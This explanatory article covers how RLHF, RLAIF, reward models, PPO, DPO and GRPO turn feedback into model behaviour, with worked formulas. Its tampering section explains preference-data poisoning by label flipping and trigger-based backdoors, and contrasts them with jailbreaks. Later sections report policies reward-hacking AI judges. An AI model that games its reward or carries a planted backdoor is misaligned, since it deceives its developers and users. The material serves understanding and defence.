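# Reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback: how it shapes model behaviour and how it can be tampered with

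## What feedback training is and what tampering with it means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. People compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In a close variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model compares the answers.

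The judgements therefore help determine how the finished model behaves. Someone who can alter them or add false ones can change the model without having access to it.

### From predicting text to answering people

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. The resulting model has a broad command of language and many facts, but pretraining does not reward it for being useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, attributes made-up facts and ignored instructions to the mismatch between predicting the next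 word on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Given a question, a purely pretrained model may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. People write examples of good answers, and developers train the model to imitate them. This trains the model to respond with answers, but good examples take time to write, and for many tasks, such as explaining something clearly or refusing tactfully, people cannot easily say what makes an answer good. Most readers can still pick the clearer of two explanations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper on an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to have its largest advantage in these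 cases, where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules.

Comparisons are more practical to collect than marks out of ten. An earlier version of the system in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used ratings from 1 to 10. Two careful labellers would often use the scale differently, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the changing quality of the model's output. Asking labellers which output was best turned out to be easier, and their answers were easier to check.

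### One prompt, two answers

In testing, Bai and colleagues used a prompt in which a user asks for help understanding how a US presidential election works, along with two answers written by people. In one, the assistant apologises, says it does not know and suggests a web search. The other is a confident explanation of the Electoral College, apparently drawn from a government website, but some of its figures are wrong. It gives the number of electors as 270, when there are 538 and 270 is the majority a candidate needs. The apology is labelled the better answer because it is honest.

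In training, the two answers to the prompt normally come from the model itself. Engineers call the model at this stage the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A person reads both answers and picks one, and the system stores the prompt, the two answers and the choice. This record is a preference pair, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The person writes nothing and doesn't have to explain the choice.

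Developers then use tens of thousands of such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They train it until the chosen answers generally score higher than the rejected ones. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read. The rest of the method depends on this, because people are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer a policy produces during training.

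In the last stage the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which keeps the text fluent and limits how far the policy can chase the score into strange territory. InstructGPT went through this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels on them at all. The human judgements had come earlier, on some 33,000 prompts, and reached the policy only through the reward model's scores. (Some newer methods train the policy on the preference pairs directly and do without a separate reward model.)

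In the election example, the person at the screen could easily pick the confident answer by mistake, because checking the number of electors takes longer than reading the paragraph. One such choice has very little effect, but if many labellers make similar ones, the reward model comes to score confident explanations higher in general. The policy then produces more of them, including on subjects that none of the labellers saw. The reward models of Bai and colleagues did score the inaccurate election answer well above the honest apology. The paper suggests that this happened because they had learned only from answers written by models, so a human-written answer of this kind may have been unlike anything in their training data. This was the worst error on that test, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

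### How the method developed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to Atari games and simulated robots before it was used on chatbots. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which looked better. Contractors without special expertise took three to five seconds over each comparison, and the system learned most of the tasks from at most a few hours of their time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it was unclear how to write a formula for scoring one by hand. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model from OpenAI. Shifting the style of its writing took only 5,000 comparisons. Summarising was less successful, because after 60,000 comparisons the model had mostly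 learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Labellers still preferred the results to summaries written by people, perhaps because a copied sentence is quick to verify.

InstructGPT extended the method in 2022 to the range of requests that customers were sending to GPT-3, with 40 contractors writing example answers and ranking the model's output. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the training had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general. Anthropic's assistant followed within weeks. Its crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers for one dataset and the more harmful for another, and for part of the project the developers updated both the reward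 model and the policy roughly every week with new judgements. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced the human labels on harmfulness with an AI model's judgements based on written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness.

Since then, a third kind of reward, given by an automatic check, has become common. Developers can use it when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has to pass a set of tests. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers all three kinds in its account of current practice: reward models trained on preferences, fixed rules that check the final answer, and AI judges, which are language models that compare or score answers.

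The developer report *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) illustrates how these fit together in an actual project. The developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with a checkable answer, so they trained an AI judge that reasons about two responses, scores each for helpfulness and has to rank one above the other. They had not validated the judge against the preferences of people who speak the Indian languages concerned. Training against the judge made the model worse at some tasks. On tasks that called for English output, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language source text instead. Mixing automatic checks back in, with a planned 70% of prompts going to the judge and 30% to the checks, did not work either.

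So combining rewards is more complicated than a list of three types suggests. The report comes from only one developer, and it describes AI and automatic rewards more clearly than human ones. It does not show in what proportions the largest laboratories combine these rewards for their current models.

### What counts as tampering

Ziegler and colleagues describe an accident that shows how much a model's behaviour depends on the reward. A change to their code reversed the reward's sign, so training pushed the model towards whatever the labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the penalty that keeps the model close to its original version, and the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent opening to continue. The researchers were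 asleep during the run and found the problem when it had finished.

No attacker was involved, and anyone who read a page of the output would have noticed the problem. Deliberate tampering can exploit the same dependence on the reward but aim for an effect that is much harder to notice. The vocabulary for it comes from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a set of standard definitions, and the 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, covers most of the terms needed here.

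**Poisoning** is interference with a model during its training, through either the data or the training process. In feedback training, the data is the obvious route. An attacker might add preference pairs, rewrite some of the answers, or only swap which answer is marked "chosen", which is called label flipping. In the election example, the attacker would only need to mark the confident, inaccurate answer as chosen. A flipped pair looks exactly like an honest mistake or difference of opinion, and feedback data contain a lot of both. Bai and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time when choosing between two answers, where guessing would give 50%.

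A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the **trigger**, is present. In a standard example from image recognition, an attacker trains a system to misclassify any picture that contains a small white square. In a language model, the trigger could be a word, a phrase or some other feature of the request. It should be rare in ordinary use, since users who hit it by accident would soon reveal the attack. This rarity also makes backdoors hard to find, because a developer can test the model on thousands of normal prompts and see normal answers every time. An attacker can also use poisoning to change the model's behaviour everywhere, for example by slanting its answers in favour of one company's products. Ordinary testing is more likely to catch that kind of change.

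Researchers usually report two numbers for such attacks. One is the **poison rate**, the share of a dataset that the attacker controls, which means little unless the reader knows which dataset was counted. If an attacker flips 500 of 10,000 preference pairs, the poison rate is 5% of the preference data. If the developer also fine-tuned the model on 90,000 example answers, the same 500 pairs are 0.5% of the two datasets combined. Both figures are correct, so a comparison between studies that count different datasets could be off by a factor of ten.

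The **attack success rate** is the share of test prompts on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For a backdoor, those prompts contain the trigger. To interpret the rate, readers also need to know how often the behaviour appears without the trigger and how often an untampered model shows it. Suppose a poisoned model gives harmful answers to 60% of prompts with the trigger. The attack has raised the rate by 55 percentage points if an untampered copy gives harmful answers to 5% of the same prompts, but by only 10 points if the untampered copy already does so on 50%.

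Poisoning damages **model integrity**, the property that a model behaves as its developer intended and is free of unauthorised changes. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's goals. Integrity is narrower than quality, since a model can be free of tampering and still be unhelpful or biased because the developer chose poor examples or the labellers rewarded the wrong things.

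### Poisoning and jailbreaking

The best-known way to make a chatbot misbehave is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a finished model to produce output its developer has tried to block, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in fiction. The attacker is normally the user, who only needs to be able to send the model text. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effect ends with the conversation and doesn't carry over to other users.

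Poisoning happens earlier than jailbreaking and requires access to the training data or the training process. The attacker may never prompt the finished model. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, so every copy of the model carries the change, and it can affect users who have done nothing unusual. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can block that kind of prompt or train the model to resist it, but one who learns of poisoning has to work out which data were bad and what the model learned from them, and may have to repeat part of the training.

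A jailbreak and a backdoor can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because a prompt triggers both. A model might refuse a dangerous request, then comply when the user adds one odd word. The word may have exploited a weakness that nobody planted, which makes it a jailbreak, or someone may have trained the model to stop refusing when it sees that word, which makes it a backdoor. The transcript would look the same either way, so telling them apart requires going back to the training data to find out how the model came to respond to the word like that.

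## How comparisons become behaviour: reward models, PPO, DPO and GRPO

A preference pair records which of two answers a person picked, but not how much better that answer was. To train a policy on these pairs, developers have to turn the choices into scores and the scores into changes in the policy's probabilities. A few formulas cover both steps, and the main training algorithms (PPO, DPO and GRPO) apply them in different ways.

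### From choices to scores

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two items. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that people tend to pick the answer with the higher reward but sometimes pick the other one. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

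Here $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and A wins about 82% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 4 gives about 98%.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%, and a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores of their finished reward model so that the answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

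The model is a simplification. A single score per answer can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't separate indifference from disagreement. If half the labellers strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, the best fit gives short and long answers equal rewards, as it would if nobody cared about length. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

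Nobody can observe the hidden rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. They usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number for the whole answer. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$L(\theta)=-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

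where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score it gives answer $y$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice that the person actually made. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is about 0.20. Had the person picked the other answer, it would be about 1.70. Training averages the loss over all pairs and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it. The surprising choice in this example pushes the two scores about four and a half times as hard as the expected one, and that is equally true if the surprise is a labelling error.

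InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples too closely) in a single pass. Training on each prompt's comparisons together solved the problem. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would have.

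### How far the policy should move

A policy trained only to score as high as possible would put all its probability on whichever answers the reward model happens to score highest, including any that it scores highly by mistake. The penalty for drifting counters this. It measures the distance from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

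$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward ($\mathbb{E}$ means average) when prompts $x$ come from a dataset $D$ and the policy writes the answers $y$. The expression $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

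$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. InstructGPT's final version had a third term, which rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, because feedback training had lowered its scores on some standard language tests.

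This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in only two ways, refusing with probability 0.6 or complying with probability 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The old probability of each answer is then multiplied by $e^{2}$, about 7.39, if its reward is 1, and by 1 if its reward is 0.

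| Case | Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × $e^{r/\beta}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rewarded | Refuse | 0.6 | 1 | 4.43 | 0.92 |
| Refusal rewarded | Comply | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Compliance rewarded | Refuse | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Compliance rewarded | Comply | 0.4 | 1 | 2.96 | 0.83 |

With the same starting model, prompt and formula, swapping the two rewards turns a model that refuses 92% of the time into one that complies 83% of the time.

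The first policy stops at 0.92 because of the penalty. A policy that always refused would get the full reward of 1, but its penalty for diverging from the reference model would be 0.26, leaving a total of 0.74. At 0.92 the average reward is slightly lower, but the penalty is only 0.13, so the total is 0.79.

The policy's behaviour depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 5, the refusal rate in the first case would rise only from 0.60 to 0.65, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it would exceed 0.9999. The effect can be even larger for rare answers. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a million, and its reward is 1 point higher than that of every alternative. At $\beta=0.5$ the answer becomes about seven times as likely but is still very rare. At $\beta=0.05$ its odds are multiplied by about 485 million, and the policy gives that answer almost every time. The KL penalty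 therefore restrains the policy only if it is large enough relative to the differences in reward. A weak penalty allows over-optimisation, where the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

A real model has far more than two possible answers, so to compute $Z(x)$, developers would have to score every text the model could write, which is impossible in practice. PPO and GRPO move towards the best policy by trial and error, while DPO rearranges the formula so that $Z(x)$ drops out.

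### DPO: training on the pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues ran the solution backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, they asked for which reward a given policy would be best. Taking the logarithm of the solution and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The $Z(x)$ term remains, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. In the example above, when refusal is rewarded, the first term is $0.5\times\log(0.917/0.6)$, or 0.21, for refusing and $0.5\times\log(0.083/0.4)$, or −0.79, for complying. The difference is 1.0, the same as the difference between the original rewards.

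The reward model's loss can therefore do without a reward model. Putting the policy $\pi_\theta$ that is in training (with $\theta$ now standing for the policy's own parameters) in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

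Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, a measure of how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. Each training step then makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit rewards still rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

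The labels now shape behaviour without anyone calculating a score for either answer. Suppose many labellers compare the refusal with the compliant answer and 73% of them choose the refusal. An implicit reward 1 higher for the refusal than for the compliant answer fits these choices best, since $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, and the two-answer policy then refuses 92% of the time. If 73% chose compliance instead, it would refuse 17% of the time. Both probabilities match those in the table.

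Dropping the separate reward model makes training much simpler. The developer needs only the policy and a frozen reference model, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarising, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text, and found that it matched or beat PPO-based training. Their largest models had 6 billion parameters, so these results alone don't show how the methods compare at the scale of current systems.

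DPO also changes which answers the policy learns from. With a reward model, the policy can keep trying new answers and getting feedback on them. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of answers that the starting model or another model wrote before training. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has some indirect evidence that this matters. One of its experiments compared two ways of training a model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Solutions from the starting model at first worked about as well as fresh ones from the current policy. The fresh ones gave clearly better results later, when the policy had changed and the old solutions no longer resembled what it would write. The experiment used imitation of correct answers, not DPO, so it supports the point only by analogy.

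Another problem with DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers. The loss can therefore fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops in likelihood faster. The probability taken from both then goes to other answers, which nobody has compared.

The main difference for tampering is that DPO has no separate reward model for a developer to inspect. When there is one, the developer can test its scores on known good and bad answers before the policy learns from them. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference labels. The developer can still calculate the implicit rewards, but they come from the policy that the labels have already changed. Experiments are needed to show whether this makes DPO easier to poison in practice.

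### PPO: small steps towards higher scores

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO was later applied to language models. For each batch, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the scores. PPO then adjusts the language model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

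To decide what counts as better, PPO trains another model, the value function, to predict the reward an unfinished answer will earn. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. In an example from Lambert, the value function predicts 0.45 early in an answer that eventually earns 0.73, so the advantage is 0.28. By the end of the answer, the prediction has reached 0.73 and the advantage is zero. This lets PPO give more credit to the parts of an answer where the predicted reward rose, even though the reward model scores only the finished text.

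The algorithm works on tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}.$$

$A$ is the advantage, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, and $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The clip function replaces any $\rho$ outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2 for $\varepsilon$. With that value, if a token's probability was 0.10 under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, PPO stops pushing it up once it passes 0.12 when the advantage is positive, and stops pushing it down once it falls below 0.08 when the advantage is negative.

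Without such a limit, several updates on the same batch can make a policy much worse. Schulman and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training without a limit averaged −0.39, while clipping averaged 0.82 and using a KL penalty instead averaged at most 0.74.

The penalty in that comparison measured distance from the previous batch's policy. The KL penalty in RLHF measures distance from the starting model, so it limits how far the policy moves in total. Clipping can't replace it, because clipping only slows the movement. A token whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12 in one batch can rise by another fifth in the next, and after ten batches its probability could be above 0.6.

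PPO uses a lot of memory because a typical setup holds four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function.

### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps PPO's clipping but removes the value function. The policy writes a whole group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average serves as the prediction. If the $G$ answers in a group have rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

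$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. In the basic version every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a checker gives 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the other six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433$, or about −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one less than the group size, another common convention, gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

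If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of the reward, so a reward of 100 for a correct answer gives the same advantage of +1.73 as a reward of 1.

As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight than prompts where the policy succeeds about half the time. When only one answer in eight is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65, and when seven are correct, the single wrong answer gets −2.65. Some researchers have therefore proposed leaving out the standard deviation. Lambert points out that this gives less weight to hard problems with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones the policy can learn most from.

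In the original experiments, the policy generated 64 answers to each question, and a reward model trained to recognise correct solutions scored them. More recent work often skips the reward model. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if an automatic check finds the answer equivalent to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

*DeepSeekMath* also examined what this training added to the model. After training, the model's most frequent answer was more likely to be correct, but the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct did not improve. *DeepSeekMath* interprets this as making correct answers the model could already produce more likely, without giving it new basic abilities. That fits the exact solution above, in which the reward only multiplies probabilities the reference model already had. The evidence is from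 one 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics problems, so the finding may not hold for longer training or larger models.

The original GRPO includes a KL penalty, but later versions sometimes drop it. *AgentMath* (2025) leaves it out so that the policy can explore more freely, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Without the penalty, the exact solution no longer applies, and nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the starting model. Clipping only controls how fast the policy moves away.

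### What each method needs from outside

The methods differ in which parts of their training material come from outside and which parts the policy produces itself.

| Method | Prompts | Answers | Labels or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model training | From a preference dataset | Usually written by an earlier version of the policy | A person or AI judge marks the better answer |
| PPO | A set without labels | Written by the policy during training | Scores from the reward model |
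| DPO | From a preference dataset | Stored in the dataset | A person or AI judge marks the better answer |
| GRPO with a reward model | A set without labels | Written by the policy, in groups | Scores from the reward model |
| GRPO with an automatic check | A set with reference answers or tests | Written by the policy, in groups | Pass or fail from the check |

Someone who controls only the prompts for PPO can influence which situations the policy is trained on, but not which answers score well. InstructGPT's PPO prompts all came from OpenAI customers. A false label in the preference data can affect the policy only by first changing the reward model.

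Rafailov and colleagues note that developers using DPO would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting their own. The prompts, both answers and the labels may then all come from people the developer doesn't know.

With an automatic check, the reference answers and the checking software determine which answers count as correct. A mistake in either affects more than one answer, because GRPO scores each answer against the rest of its group. If a faulty check passes one of the six wrong answers in the group of eight, that answer's advantage changes from −0.58 to +1.29, and training makes it more likely. The advantage of each of the two correct answers drops from +1.73 to +1.29, the same as the wrong one's.

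## How AI models supply the feedback

The Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on whether a person or a language model compared the two answers, so a model can make the comparison while the rest of the training stays the same. Lambert recounts that AI feedback began with these pairwise comparisons and later spread to evaluation and to grading against written criteria, all tasks that annotators used to do.

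### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* starts from an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. In the first phase, this model corrects its own answers. For example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The model then follows a written instruction to identify what is harmful in that answer, and writes a short criticism about privacy and the law. After a second instruction to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea.

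Each pair of instructions expresses one principle. The researchers wrote 16 such pairs, and the system drew one at random for each of four rounds of criticism and rewriting. It did this for 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had generated the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, skipping them made little difference to the harmlessness scores.

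In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge chooses between them according to a principle. A reward model, which the paper calls a preference model, learns from these AI comparisons on harmlessness (182,831 in total) and from 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the fine-tuned model against the reward model's scores, as in RLHF.

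Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. It also rarely dodged sensitive questions. Some of this advantage may come from a change in instructions rather than from the AI labels. In the final tests, Anthropic asked workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that evaded the subject. Workers had produced the human harmlessness labels earlier, without that instruction, and had probably favoured evasive answers.

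With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards users or added stock reassurances that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

### From a verdict to an update

The judging prompt starts with a few solved examples, followed by the conversation, one principle, the two answers labelled A and B, and an unfinished last line to be completed with one of those letters. One such principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The system can read the probabilities the judge gives to the two letters and scale them to add up to 1, so the judge doesn't have to write out a verdict.

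Suppose answer A refuses to help with the neighbour's wifi and answer B complies. The judge gives the letter A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.20, with the rest going to other tokens. Scaled, these become 0.75 and 0.25. This is a soft label, which records how strongly the judge favours A, whereas a hard label would record only that A won. The reward model's loss for a soft label is

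$$L=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $p$ is the scaled probability of A and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, which here means a gap of $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.10. If the reward model currently scores the two answers equally, the update raises A's score relative to B's. If the gap is already wider than 1.10, the update narrows it. A hard label sets $p$ to 1 and pushes the gap wider without limit.

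The policy comes next. Take the earlier two-answer model, which refuses with probability 0.6 before training, and keep $\beta$ at 0.5. A gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of refusing by 9, and the best policy refuses 93% of the time. Had the judge put 0.99 on A, the gap would be 4.6 and the policy would refuse more than 99.99% of the time. (A real reward model fits many pairs at once, so no single verdict fixes the gap.)

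An overconfident judge can therefore make a policy extreme even when it picks the right answer. The researchers saw this when they had the judge reason step by step before choosing. The judge usually settled on one answer while reasoning, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60 worked better. In the example, a label of 0.60 would give a refusal rate of 77%.

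### Using the judge's score as the reward

A reward model's scores become less reliable as training moves the policy away from the kind of answers in the preference data. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study from Google, removed the reward model and sent each new answer straight to the judge, which rated it from 1 to 10. The score is an average over the possible ratings,

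$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x),$$

where $P(i\mid y,x)$ is the probability that the judge gives rating $i$ to answer $y$. If it puts 0.2 on a rating of 7, 0.5 on 8 and 0.3 on 9, the score is 8.1. The system rescales this to lie between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

Human evaluators preferred summaries from the directly trained policy to those from the supervised fine-tuned model 74% of the time. The figure was 68% for a policy trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size. When the two policies were compared directly, evaluators preferred the one trained without a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after an adjustment for length. Direct training needs more computation, because the judge has to run on every answer in training instead of once per pair when labelling a dataset. The researchers used a smaller judge for this reason.

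*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a more recent version. In its baseline experiment, the judge read a solution to a mathematics problem and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six votes out of eight gave 0.75. The judge was a smaller model than the policy and stayed frozen throughout. The reward kept rising after the policy's true accuracy had begun to fall, because the policy had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

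### Grading against a list of criteria

One overall score gives little indication of what the judge was looking for. A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria, each with a weight, and the judge only decides whether each one holds. Negative weights mark faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way of combining the verdicts:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}.$$

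Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. An answer scores higher if it meets the positive criteria and avoids the faults.

Suppose a user asks what to do about a missed dose of medicine. The rubric gives 5 points for warning against a double dose, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist and 1 for plain language. Recommending a dose without knowing the medicine has a weight of −4, so an answer earns 4 points for avoiding that fault. A plainly worded answer that gives the warning and avoids the fault, but doesn't suggest a pharmacist, scores $(5+1+4)/13$, or 0.77. If it also recommended a dose, it would score 0.46. A blank answer would score 0.31 for avoiding the fault, so the choice of criteria and weights matters as much as the judge's accuracy.

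Writing a separate list of criteria for every prompt takes people a lot of work. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. AI models also graded responses against these criteria, so human expertise entered mainly through the reference answers.

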